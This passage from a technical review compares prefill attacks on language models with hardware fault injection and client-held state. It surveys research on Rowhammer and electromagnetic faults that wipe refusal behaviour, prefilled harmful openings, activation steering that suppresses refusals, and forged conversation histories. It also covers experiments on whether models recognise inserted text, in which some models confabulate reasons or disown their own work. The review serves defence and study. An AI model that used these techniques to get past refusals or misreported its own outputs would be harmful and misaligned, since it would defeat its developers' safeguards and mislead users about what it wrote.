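| Coalson and colleagues | Rowhammer on one type of graphics card | A program on the same card, with error correction off |
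| Horvath and colleagues | Electromagnetic pulses on two small computers | Physical access to the device |
| Hossain and colleagues, Ganesh and colleagues | None | The ability to write to the cache |
| Yamamoto and Matsuura | None | A program on the same card, with error correction off |
| Wang and colleagues | Rowhammer on one desktop computer, with help | A program on the same machine and access to the same chat service |

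Attackers also need information about the target. Coalson and colleagues assume the attacker knows the weights of the model or a close relative, and Horvath and colleagues chose their wipes using open copies. The attack by Wang and colleagues requires knowing how the serving system is set up, but doesn't require choosing particular weights to damage. These conditions are easier to meet for open-weight models and public serving software than for a company's private system.

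Physical access is easiest to get to devices outside data centres. Horvath and colleagues used laboratory equipment in their refusal tests, but confirmed that a set-up costing less than $1,000 could also cause faults on the Orin.

Since anyone can edit an open-weight model on their own machine, Horvath and colleagues consider their attack most relevant to locked-down devices whose model is secret or controls what the device does.

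## Can a model tell that it did not write its own opening?

A bit flipped by a fault looks like any other bit, so a device can't detect the change unless its designers have added a check. Inserted text offers more clues, because a language model can compare the text's style and content with how it would normally answer. Some models can recognise text they didn't write, though not reliably.

Researchers look for three signs. Detection means the model says, when asked, that someone else wrote part of its reply. Resistance means it abandons the position in the inserted text, whether or not it says why. An internal trace is a difference in the model's activations or probabilities that may never appear in its output. Refusal-state erosion, the fading refusal signal that Yang and colleagues measured, is a trace of a prefill's effect on the model, but it doesn't show whether the model distinguishes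 the inserted words from its own.

### A test with harmless questions

A model that abandons a harmful opening may be refusing harmful content, or it may recognize that it did not write the opening. To separate these explanations, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked eight models about everyday preferences, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions, and the researchers put each one to every model in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way every time, which left between 346 and 673.

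The team then inserted text into the model's side of the conversation, usually text that argued for the option the model normally rejects. The inserted text was a piece of reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, the first 25 or so words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply. After the model responded, the team told it that someone might have tampered with its earlier text and asked whether it had written all of that text itself. The model had to answer without reasoning first.

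The team scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of inserted texts that a model disowns and the share of its own texts that it accepts. A model that always reported tampering would catch every insertion but score only 50%, the same as guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%, depending on the kind of text. It never disowned its own text, so a score of 68% means that it caught only about 35% of the insertions.

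Two smaller Claude models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash also beat chance. The other four models hardly ever disowned anything.

Claude Opus 4.5 was much better at detecting prefills when it could reason before answering, or when the question explained in detail how prefills work. Under the strongest questioning, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. Its score for earlier replies rose from near chance to about 70%.

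A warning in the system text, before the conversation began, also raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But with the warning, the model sometimes went back on answers it had written itself. In the test with earlier replies, this happened 12% of the time, up from 1% without the warning.

### Detection and resistance

It seems natural that a model would first notice foreign text and then turn away from it. The evidence doesn't support this. Across all the models and kinds of text, the correlation between detection and resistance was 0.08, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together and 0 that they are unrelated. For Claude Opus 4.5, one occurred without the other in about a third of the tests or more:

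| Inserted text | Disowned it but followed it | Turned away without disowning it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of an answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

In one test, the inserted opening praised colour-coding over text labels for organising folders. Claude Opus 4.5 finished the sentence, then wrote that it would actually lean towards text labels. Of the replies in which it departed from the inserted view, 27% openly corrected the inserted text, while 40% gave its usual answer without acknowledging the change.

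Whether a model resisted the inserted text depended mostly on what the text argued for. In every model, the odds of turning away were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text opposed the model's usual preference as when it agreed. This suggests that models often return to their usual preferences without recognising that they didn't write the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never completed a harmful answer in the tests by Brůna and colleagues, but it could have been doing the same, so its resistance doesn't show that it knew someone else had written the opening.

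### Style, success and stray formatting

Detection depended more on style. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text while keeping its argument the same. This multiplied the odds of detection by about 5 for Claude Opus 4.5, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. The rewording had almost no effect on resistance.

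A model that relies on style may correctly identify text it didn't write without any record of what it wrote. Claude Opus 4.5 often gave reasons of this kind. For inserted openings, 77% of its explanations mentioned a voice unlike its own, and 57% mentioned claims that didn't fit an AI, such as having a favourite snack.

The detection of inserted reasoning is the most impressive result, but the way the text was inserted gave it away. Customers can't write into Claude's hidden reasoning, so the team put the text in the visible reply, after a tag that marks it as thinking. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely writes that tag when it answers a casual question. In 97% of the cases where it detected inserted reasoning and explained why, it pointed to an oddity in the structure, usually this tag. Models don't always explain accurately how they reached an answer, but here the clue was plain to see. The 95% figure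 is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would recognise foreign text in its real reasoning.

More realistic conversations contain more of these clues. The team also showed models records of long software-repair tasks and asked whether they had done the work. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models were more likely to say they had done the work when the attempt had succeeded, so they were partly judging its quality. Claude Opus 4.6 denied doing almost all of the work, including most of its own successful attempts.

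A fault in the testing software added another clue by putting hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages when saved conversations were reloaded. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason to think the messages weren't its own, and removing them changed the results substantially.

In another test, earlier turns described seriously harmful actions by the model, and Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. This result is hard to interpret because the team had no examples of the model really behaving that way. The model may have recognised that it had not written the text, or it may disown any bad behaviour attributed to it.

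To remove most of these differences, the team gave 14 models the same conversations and replaced some of the assistant's turns with text from another source. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with a score of 0.80, which means it would rate a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original one about 80% of the time. So a model can still have some ability to tell the two apart when the obvious clues are gone.

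Models rarely use this ability unless asked. When the team only asked them to continue the altered conversations, they almost never remarked on the replaced turns, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found the ability shallow and inconsistent.

### After a successful attack

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested what models say about a harmful reply they have just helped to write, which harmless questions don't show. They used 1,085 harmful requests and ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After each reply, they asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

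They focused on requests where the prefill had changed whether the model refused. On average, the models claimed 25% of the prefilled replies as intended. Qwen3-14B was best at distinguishing these from its ordinary replies, claiming 13% of the prefilled ones and 87% of the others. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little or no ability to tell them apart.

A model can disown a reply as an accident without recognising that someone else wrote part of it. When Nguyen and colleagues asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three of the Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not it had a prefill. Two of these models had disowned many harmful replies under the first question, but when the prefill was harmless and off-topic, they did not distinguish replies with a prefill from replies without one. Their answers seem to have been a reaction to harm. That explanation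 doesn't fit the two Gemma models tested this way, which disowned harmless prefills at least as clearly as harmful ones.

Evidence from the models' internal workings supports the same conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues edited the weights of six models to remove a pattern of activity associated with refusing. Afterwards, the models claimed prefilled and ordinary replies as their own at nearly the same rate. But removing a random pattern also reduced the difference between the two rates in several models, so the refusal pattern isn't the only factor. Its role was clearest in the largest Gemma model, where removing it almost eliminated the difference, while random edits left the difference near its original level.

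Training can improve the answers, but it doesn't make a model safer. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to label their own replies as theirs and prefilled ones as not theirs. All six models with at least 8 billion parameters got better at this, but not at answering the question about tampering. Most also became more likely to continue a harmful prefill, by up to 29 percentage points. The training rewarded only the models' later answers about a reply, but it changed the same weights that generate replies.

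### Certainty as a trace

A model may register a difference that it doesn't report. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for one in how certain models are about the next token. They measured this by the entropy of the model's probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Low entropy means high certainty. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is about 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.06.

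In one experiment, five chat models from different developers each answered the same 20 questions, then read all the models' answers presented as its own. Each model was most certain when reading the answers it had written. If one model's writing were just more predictable, every model would have been more certain when reading it, so the pattern suggests a match between a model and its own text.

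The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It also depended on training. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released copies from several stages of training, the base model showed no effect. After training on example conversations, the model was more certain about its own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. Later training extended the effect to its own text outside that turn.

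This recognition needn't involve any idea of authorship. A model's own text contains few words to which it assigns a low probability, and reading such text tends to make the model more certain about what follows. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a pattern in the activations of a Llama model that tracked how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the activations towards high surprise made the model less certain, and pushing them the opposite way made it more certain. They don't know what else contributes to the effect.

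A prefill can also conflict with something the model was about to say. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the Llama chat model usually chose the same few foods, while its base model gave more varied answers. If the researchers started the chat model's answer with "Haggis is", it was less certain over the rest of the reply than when the request had asked about haggis. The same happened in all eight subjects they tried, including sports and inventions. The base model showed the opposite effect, perhaps because the prefill narrowed a very open question.

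### Swapping the stored request

These findings suggest that a model can compare its answer with something it stored earlier. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by changing what was stored and keeping the answer the same.

The researchers told the Llama model that there was a 50% chance that someone had written the beginning of its answer. It had to answer a request and then judge whether this had happened. The requests came in pairs, one open ("Think of a food") and one specific ("Describe haggis"), with the same number of tokens, so the researchers could replace the KV cache entries for one request with those for the other, position by position, without changing the words of the conversation.

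In the first version of the experiment, the model answered the open request freely and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then swapped in the cached entries for the specific request. If the model had written about another food, its answer no longer matched the cached request. The swap produced a false report of a prefill in all eight subjects, though in some only at certain points in the reply.

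In the second version, the model received the open request with a prefill about a specific topic, such as haggis. The researchers used the five topics for which the model reliably detected the prefill, giving a probability of between 56% and 99% that one was present. When they kept the prefill but replaced the open request with a specific one that matched it, the probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

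The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it began to judge. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when asked, instead of keeping a running record of which words are its own. This helps explain why models rarely mention insertions spontaneously.

The verdict didn't depend on the surprise signal. The researchers split the effect of the swap into the part that overlapped with their patterns for surprise and certainty and the part that didn't. The overlapping part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the rest reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore carry a trace of foreign text that doesn't affect its verdict on that text.

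Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the swapped entries as a record of what the model intended to write. But the entries also represent the request, so a simpler possible explanation is that an answer beginning with haggis looks natural because the request appears to have asked about haggis. The experiment doesn't clearly separate a stored intention from a stored question. In either case, the model judged the answer against its cached state, and changing that state changed the verdict. The test covered only one model, now well behind the best, and a few simple requests.

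### Making an inserted word seem intended

An earlier experiment comes closer to isolating an intention. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it, a question Nguyen and colleagues later borrowed. The models usually said it was an accident.

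Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the forced word appeared. Lindsey found this pattern by recording the activations when someone asked the model about bread and subtracting the average for other words. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly less likely to call the word an accident, and it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread.

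The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with controls for other explanations. One control added the pattern for a different word, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the added pattern had overwritten it. The most informative control added the "bread" pattern after the forced word, while the model was processing the question about it. This didn't make the model more likely to accept the word, so the pattern had to be present before the word to have an effect.

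The result suggests that the model uses its earlier computations, including its prediction of what it would say. Lindsey proposes that part of the attention mechanism compares that prediction with the word in the reply. Such a comparison would help the model notice prefills, but the experiment didn't identify the part responsible.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models. It appeared only when Lindsey changed a limited range of layers slightly over halfway through the model. Adding a pattern about two-thirds of the way through had no such effect, although that depth worked best in a related test where models had to notice an added pattern and name it. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in only about 20% of trials. Lindsey concludes that models probably have several narrow abilities of this kind, not a general view of their own workings.

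Both experiments show a weakness in relying on a model to judge whether it wrote a piece of text. The model compares the text with other stored state, which can reveal a change to one of them, but someone who can alter both can make them agree. A customer who only prefills a reply leaves the stored request as the server computed it, so the model may still be able to detect a mismatch. Someone who controls the machine can change the cache and activations too. The experiments weren't attacks, and they used harmless prompts and full access to the model, but in both, changing stored state was enough to make the model accept words it hadn't written.

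## Where does the comparison with state corruption hold, and where does it fail?

A prefill and an injected fault can each make a system do something it would normally refuse, without the attacker changing the request. The table compares a fault that gets a wrong PIN accepted with a prefill that gets a harmful question answered.

| Feature | Fault in a PIN check | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| The request | A wrong PIN, entered normally | A harmful question, asked normally |
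| When the attacker acts | After the program has compared the PINs | Where the model would have written its first words |
| How the attacker gets in | By disturbing the hardware | Through a feature of the service, or by running the model |
| The computation | At least one step goes wrong | Every step is correct |
| What changes | A stored value or an executed instruction | Readable text in the token sequence |
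| How long the change lasts | Until something overwrites the value | At least until the end of the reply |
| Whether the system can recover | Only if its designers added another check | Sometimes, because the model can still refuse later |

### What the attacks have in common

Both attackers get past the point where the system normally stops them. The fault occurs after the program has compared the PINs. Refusal training has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a reply, and a prefill supplies those tokens before the model writes anything.

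The change affects later steps in both systems. Once the PIN program has marked a user as authenticated, it relies on that record and doesn't check the PIN again. A language model conditions each new token on the prefill and the tokens it has generated since, so one prefilled sentence can shape a whole answer.

Tests that vary only the input miss both attacks. Someone could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs on a card without discovering that a voltage glitch bypasses the check. Similarly, the smaller Llama 2 model looked safe when Vega and colleagues sent it harmful requests without a prefill. Hossain and colleagues note that input filters also miss changes to the KV cache, because these changes happen after the text has entered the model. A prefill is easier to catch because it arrives as text, but a filter that reads only the user's message will miss it.

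In both fault injection and prefill attacks, the information needed for the right decision can survive the attack. After a fault, a device may still hold both the correct PIN and the wrong one that was entered. Kwon's probe found a clear sign of harm in a model's activations even when a prefill had made the model comply.

### A skipped PIN check and a skipped refusal

Programs often make a security decision in one place. According to MITRE's *CWE-1332*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, a single branch instruction typically determines whether a password is accepted. If a fault makes the processor skip that instruction, the device may accept a wrong PIN, as a smart card does in MITRE's example.

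A language model has no single instruction that decides whether it refuses, and it can begin a refusal at any token. Shallow refusal training makes the first few tokens act much like a single check, so an attack that gets past them often succeeds. But the request and the prefill both stay in the sequence, and the model uses them at each step, so it can still refuse later.

In an example from Brůna and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash was given a prefilled opening and began a tutorial on making counterfeit goods, then wrote "But wait, this is a terrible idea" and said it couldn't continue.

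A made-up calculation shows how much these repeated chances could matter. Suppose a model has a probability $r$ of turning back at each sentence of a harmful answer, independently of the others. It then finishes an answer of $n$ sentences with probability

$$(1 - r)^n.$$

If the chance $r$ of turning back at each sentence is 0.1%, the model has a 97% chance of finishing a 30-sentence answer. That chance falls to 55% if $r$ is 2%, and to 4% if $r$ is 10%. Even a weak tendency to reconsider can therefore stop many long answers, though the model may already have written some harmful text. The PIN program can't recover in this way unless its designers make it check the PIN again.

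Nothing malfunctions during a prefill attack, so the usual ways of detecting faults don't help. The supply voltage is normal, error-correcting memory finds no errors, and repeating the calculation gives essentially the same probabilities. The attacker may also be a paying customer using a documented feature.

The victims differ too. A customer who prefills a reply changes only their own conversation, although the answer may help them harm other people. In the BlockJack attack, Wang and colleagues used a fault to change the answer that another user received.

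### Which states each attack can produce

The sharpest difference between the attacks is in the states they can produce. If the weights are fixed and the system runs normally, the text determines the KV cache. With $\theta$ for the weights and $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ for all the tokens so far, the cache is

$$C = f_\theta(x_1, \ldots, x_n).$$

The caches that some text can produce form a set,

$$R = \{ f_\theta(x) : x \text{ is a token sequence the model can read} \}.$$

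A prefill changes $x$, so the resulting cache is always in $R$. A fault can change $C$ directly and may leave a cache that no text would produce. A fault in the weights changes $\theta$, so even an unaltered conversation can produce a different cache.

A prefill puts the model in the same internal state as if it had written those words itself. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for standard transformers with ordinary training, two different token sequences almost surely produce different internal states. They found no two sequences with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from a model's internal states.

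The decoder state contains the words but no separate record of who wrote them, so a model can detect a prefill only from clues in the text.

Text can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible caches. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 ($2^{17}$) tokens and stores about a million bits of keys and values for each token in the sequence, which is realistic for a model with 8 billion parameters. If the earlier text is fixed, the next token can produce at most $2^{17}$ different cache entries, but a million bits can take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different values. After a single bit flip, the entry could have come from other text only if another token's entry differed from the original in exactly that bit, which is extremely unlikely.

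In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied whether any text could produce the activations of a steered model. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations, for instance to suppress refusals. They proved that, almost surely, no token sequence produces the steered activations. Even if someone chooses the numbers so that the activations at one token match those of another text, the activations almost surely differ at the next token.

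The proof relies on the smoothness of the functions inside a transformer, which makes the distance between the steered state and any particular natural state a smooth function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weight settings, so Mishra and colleagues only needed to find one setting for which the distance isn't zero.

The researchers also used the algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues to search for text that would produce the same activations, in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The search recovered the original requests from normal activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and request. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original request, and when the researchers gave that text to the unsteered model, it answered as it normally would.

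The proof treats activations as exact numbers, while real computers round them. A test on a model with heavily rounded weights gave the same result, but the proof doesn't cover such models or bit flips. The argument about bit flips therefore depends on the number of possible caches.

### Different states, similar answers

A model can give much the same answer from two different internal states. Mishra and colleagues showed a model examples of harmful questions with harmful answers before asking a new question. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often complied, as it did under steering. But adding examples moved its activations further from those produced by steering.

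The distinction between forcing words and steering activations still matters for safety tests, because a model can resist one method and fail under the other. Mishra and colleagues tried 572 harmful requests on several models, either forcing the first word of the reply or steering the activations. For an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the attack success rate was 4% with no attack, 93% with a forced first word and 99% with steering. For a version that developers had hardened by disturbing its activations during training, the rate was 0% both with no attack and with a forced first word, but 91% with steering.

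These rates come from searching the replies for set phrases, so they don't measure how useful the answers were. The tests also used only one forced word. Even so, the hardened model's results show that passing a prefill test doesn't mean a model will withstand changes to its internal state. A successful steering attack also doesn't show that some text input would have the same effect.

### Where the boundary blurs

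In practice, the same text produces the same cache except for small rounding differences. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

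A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would produce the same results.

These small differences can change a reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same input produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most likely token. $R$ therefore more realistically contains a small cluster of caches for each text. These clusters still occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible caches.

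Some faults also leave the system in a state that text could have produced. If a fault changes a token's number in memory before the model reads it, the model processes a different token. The inverted PIN check also ends in a normal state. A prefill is closer to these cases than to Dullien's weird states, because it reaches a normal state by an unusual path.

BlockJack shows how a fault can produce a mixture of cache entries that no single text would normally produce. When the fault makes a request read another user's cache block, the keys in that block can keep position information from the other user's text. The model may then process words as if they were in a different part of the sequence.

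Checking whether the text and the cache agree can distinguish a corrupted cache from a prefill. Karvonen and colleagues study ways for customers to check that a company ran the model it promised. One method records some of the model's activations and compares them with activations recomputed from the text. The researchers point out that a match shows only that the activations are consistent with the text. A dishonest company could write any text, run the model over it and pass the check.

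By the same reasoning, this check could detect a corrupted cache but would miss a prefill. Rebuilding the cache from the text would repair the corruption but reproduce the prefill's effect.

Karvonen and colleagues also reproduce the random draws to test whether the model generated the words. A sampler gets its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. When two computers used the same model and seed, over 98% of their tokens matched. The test would usually detect an opening that the model was very unlikely to generate, because the sampler would have drawn different tokens.

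### From one in a million to certain

A language model gives every token some probability, however small. With no restrictions on sampling, it could therefore write any opening by itself. The probability of an opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.0001, 0.02 and 0.5, the probability of all three is

$$0.0001 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.000001,$$

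or one in a million. An attacker who only repeated the request would need about a million attempts on average to get this opening. In 115 attempts, the number FAR.AI used, the chance of seeing it would be about 0.01%. A prefill makes it certain on the first attempt.

An instruction in the prompt can make a reply more likely to start a certain way but can't force it to. Anthropic warns developers who replace prefills with system instructions that the opening isn't guaranteed, and advises them to check the text.

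Fault attacks, like prefill attacks, can make a rare event happen reliably. MITRE notes that electrical disturbances can make processors skip instructions, and that attackers can cause this more often or more reliably. But a skipped instruction departs from the program however rarely it happens, while a prefilled opening with a one-in-a-million chance is still one the model could have sampled.

Many services change those probabilities by discarding unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order of likelihood, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, the sampler sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero.

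In the example, the first token has a probability of 0.0001, so a top-p sampler set to 95% would almost certainly discard it. The service would then never write this opening, no matter how often someone repeated the request, but a prefill could still put it there. A service that always chooses the most likely token has only one possible reply to each request, apart from rounding differences.

The sampler, as well as the model, determines whether the system could have written a prefilled opening itself. But the sampler doesn't affect the state that a given text produces, so developers can always recreate a prefilled state in a test by supplying the same tokens, even if their own service would never generate them.

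A faulty sampler can act like an accidental prefill. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Once such a token is in the sequence, a model continues from it as it would from any other.

### Data held by the client

Web applications offer an alternative comparison. A web server often handles each request separately and has the user's browser store information between requests, for example in a small file called a cookie. MITRE's *CWE-642*, "External Control of Critical State Data", covers programs that store security-critical information where unauthorised people can access it.

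In MITRE's example, a website checks a user's password and records the result in a cookie as "authenticated=true". An attacker can create the same cookie without knowing the password. The entry also lists shopping carts that let customers change a price by editing a hidden field. In both cases, the server works correctly but trusts data that the attacker controls.

The comparison with state corruption holds closely for edited conversation histories, because many chat services accept the client's record of what the model said earlier. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) trace attacks through edited histories to this reliance on the client. They propose keeping the history on the server or attaching a cryptographic signature that reveals changes. MITRE recommends very similar measures for CWE-642 (External Control of Critical State Data), which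 are to store the state on the server or protect it with a message authentication code, which also reveals changes.

How well the comparison fits depends on whether the designer expects people to change the data. MITRE attributes the weakness to programmers who don't expect this. Anthropic, however, tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves, so an edited history doesn't surprise the company. A business that builds a chatbot on top of a model and lets each customer's browser store the conversation may still assume that the returned history is genuine when a customer has rewritten it.

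MITRE also warns that CWE-642 is broad and advises users to look for a narrower entry, such as "External Control of Assumed-Immutable Web Parameter". The term "assumed-immutable" fits the business that trusts its customers' browsers, but not the developer who deliberately writes an example conversation.

The comparison with client-held data fits a prefill better than the comparison with a fault does, though it fits an edited conversation history better still. The attacker supplies text through an interface, and the system processes it correctly. The service may expect this text, but refusal training mostly prepares a model for openings it writes itself. According to Brůna and colleagues, the core weakness is that the model treats text presented as its own earlier output as authoritative.

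Someone who prefills a reply typically invents its opening, so an attacker usually has no original to alter. A cookie or conversation history, by contrast, should contain what the server sent earlier, so the server can sign it and check it when it returns. If a service required a signature on prefilled text, it would in effect ban prefills, except when a client sent back part of a genuine reply for the model to continue.

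A prefill also gives the attacker less control than the forged cookie does. The website grants access to anyone whose cookie contains "authenticated=true", whereas a prefill only changes the probabilities of later words. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never completed a harmful answer after a prefill.

The comparison with web applications holds only when the attacker reaches the model through a service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has direct access to it. Russinovich and Salem note that their remedies mainly apply to models behind an API. They suggest that an open model would have to be modified to check signatures itself.

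A cache corrupted by a hardware fault fits the comparison with state corruption much better. The client never held that data, and no supported interface lets a customer edit it. The cache may also contain numbers that no text would produce.

The false cache matches that Wu and colleagues exploited fall between the two comparisons. The attacker sends only ordinary requests and the hardware works correctly, but the server loads the wrong keys and values when it processes another customer's request. If the false match covers the start of the sequence, the resulting state is one that some text other than that request would produce.

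## How is state protected in devices, and what can protect a decoder?

Designers can make a device's state harder to corrupt, or add checks that detect corruption. Error-correcting memory does some of both. But Horvath and colleagues point out that a concentrated electromagnetic pulse can flip more neighbouring bits at once than this memory can correct, and that many chips for robots and similar devices lack it. Recent studies of Rowhammer on graphics processors, which Wang and colleagues review, recommend monitoring how many errors the memory corrects, because a sudden rise may indicate an attack.

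A device can also do an important calculation twice and compare the results. This catches a glitch that affects only one run, but not a fault in stored data, because both runs read the same wrong value.

Sensors can detect an abnormal voltage or electromagnetic field and make the device reset itself or erase its secrets. They don't help against Rowhammer, which uses ordinary memory accesses at normal voltage. Random delays make a pulse harder to time, but an attacker can compensate by trying more often. Horvath and colleagues attacked Jetson computers that already had irregular timing, and overcame it through repetition.

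Horvath and colleagues recommend using cryptographic hashes to detect persistent faults in a language model's weights. The device computes a short fingerprint of the weights in memory and compares it with a trusted fingerprint in secure storage. Checking every weight before every reply would be slow, so they suggest checking only the components that matter most for refusals, or running the check when the device is idle. The next check would detect a wiped component, but it would miss a transient fault that corrupts one run of the model and leaves the stored weights intact.

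### Why encryption doesn't stop faults

The Jetson computers encrypt their memory, but the pulses still worked. Encryption stops someone who taps the memory's wiring from reading the data, but it doesn't let the processor detect whether the data has changed.

Every possible encrypted block decrypts to something, so the processor uses the random bytes that a fault produces as if they were weights.

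Encryption prevents an attacker from choosing which bits of a weight to flip. But random bytes can harm a language model more than one wrong bit, because the wipes depended on enormous numbers. Horvath and colleagues expect the same pulses to produce fewer of these numbers on a device without encryption, but they leave open whether that would make an attack harder.

A message authentication code fills the gap. When the processor writes data $m$ to address $a$, it also computes and stores a short tag,

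$$t = \text{MAC}_K(a, n, m),$$

where $K$ is a secret key and $n$ is a counter that increases with every write. When it reads the data back, it recomputes the tag and stops if the two differ. The address prevents an attacker from moving a valid block to another place, and the counter prevents them from restoring an old block together with its old tag. With a 64-bit tag, a random change has a chance of about one in 18 billion billion of passing.

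The tags take up memory, and checking them takes time. They protect data only while it is in memory. The processor has to calculate with decrypted numbers, so a fault inside it can still corrupt them. If a weight is already wrong when the processor computes its tag, the tag will match the wrong value.

A prefill passes all of these checks, because the server stores and processes it correctly. Defences against prefills therefore have to limit who can write the assistant's text, or change how the model and the server respond to it.

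### Limiting who writes the assistant's text

The simplest defence is to refuse prefills, as several companies now do. This stops prefill attacks by customers who can reach the model only through the service, however badly the model handles prefills. It doesn't stop attacks that use earlier assistant turns or limits on sampling.

The server can prevent a client from inventing conversation history by storing the conversation, or by encrypting or signing the model's part of it and checking that part when the client sends it back.

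Anthropic added a check of this kind in 2026. Its API gives developers Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which they send back with each new message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now accepts a block only with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed, in which case the model answers without that reasoning.

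The check ties valid data to its original place, much as a memory tag does by using the address. Encryption already hid a block's contents, but a customer could still put a genuine block into an altered conversation.

Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. A user could get Claude to reveal the encrypted reasoning by editing the conversation that precedes a reasoning block. The company doesn't present the check as a defence against harmful requests, and it would be a weak one. It stops customers from reusing genuine reasoning in an edited conversation, but it has nothing to compare in an invented conversation without reasoning blocks.

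The rule applies to every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For four other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. On some models, Anthropic also restricts each block to the account that created it and any linked accounts. Developers who shorten old messages or change tools during a conversation may have to adapt their programs. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many AI providers, warns that enforcement depends on which provider handles the request.

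### Training a model to recover

Developers can also train a model to refuse after a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues did this with the smaller Llama 2 chat model, using 256 harmful requests. Each request $x$ came with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training increased

$$\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k}),$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time $k$ was zero, as in ordinary refusal training. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100, so the model saw replies that began to comply and then abruptly refused. The researchers mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers, to keep its normal behaviour the same.

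After retraining, the success rate of prefill attacks fell from 42% to 3% for five-token prefills and from 57% to 4.5% for forty-token ones. The model also resisted other attacks better. On one set of requests, an attack that adds computer-generated text to the prompt succeeded 19% of the time, down from 66%. The quality of the model's answers fell slightly. A judge preferred them to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before retraining.

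The protection weakens when a prefill is much longer than the openings used in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that a Gemma 2 model trained in this way refused between 47% and 61% of requests with a harmful prefill of 500 tokens, depending on the test set, while the original model refused almost none. Ordinary further training can also undo the protection. After 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, the refusal rate with a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%.

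Lyu and colleagues propose looking for a model's weak points during training. For each request, their method inserts short pieces of harmful text at random places in a refusal, selects the insertion most likely to make the current model continue harmfully, and trains the model to resume refusing from there. The training improved resistance to harmful text in the middle of a reply and was competitive with other methods against prefills.

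Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B to answer a prefilled request as they would answer the same request without a prefill. They measured the difference

$$P(\text{comply} \mid x, \hat{y}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x),$$

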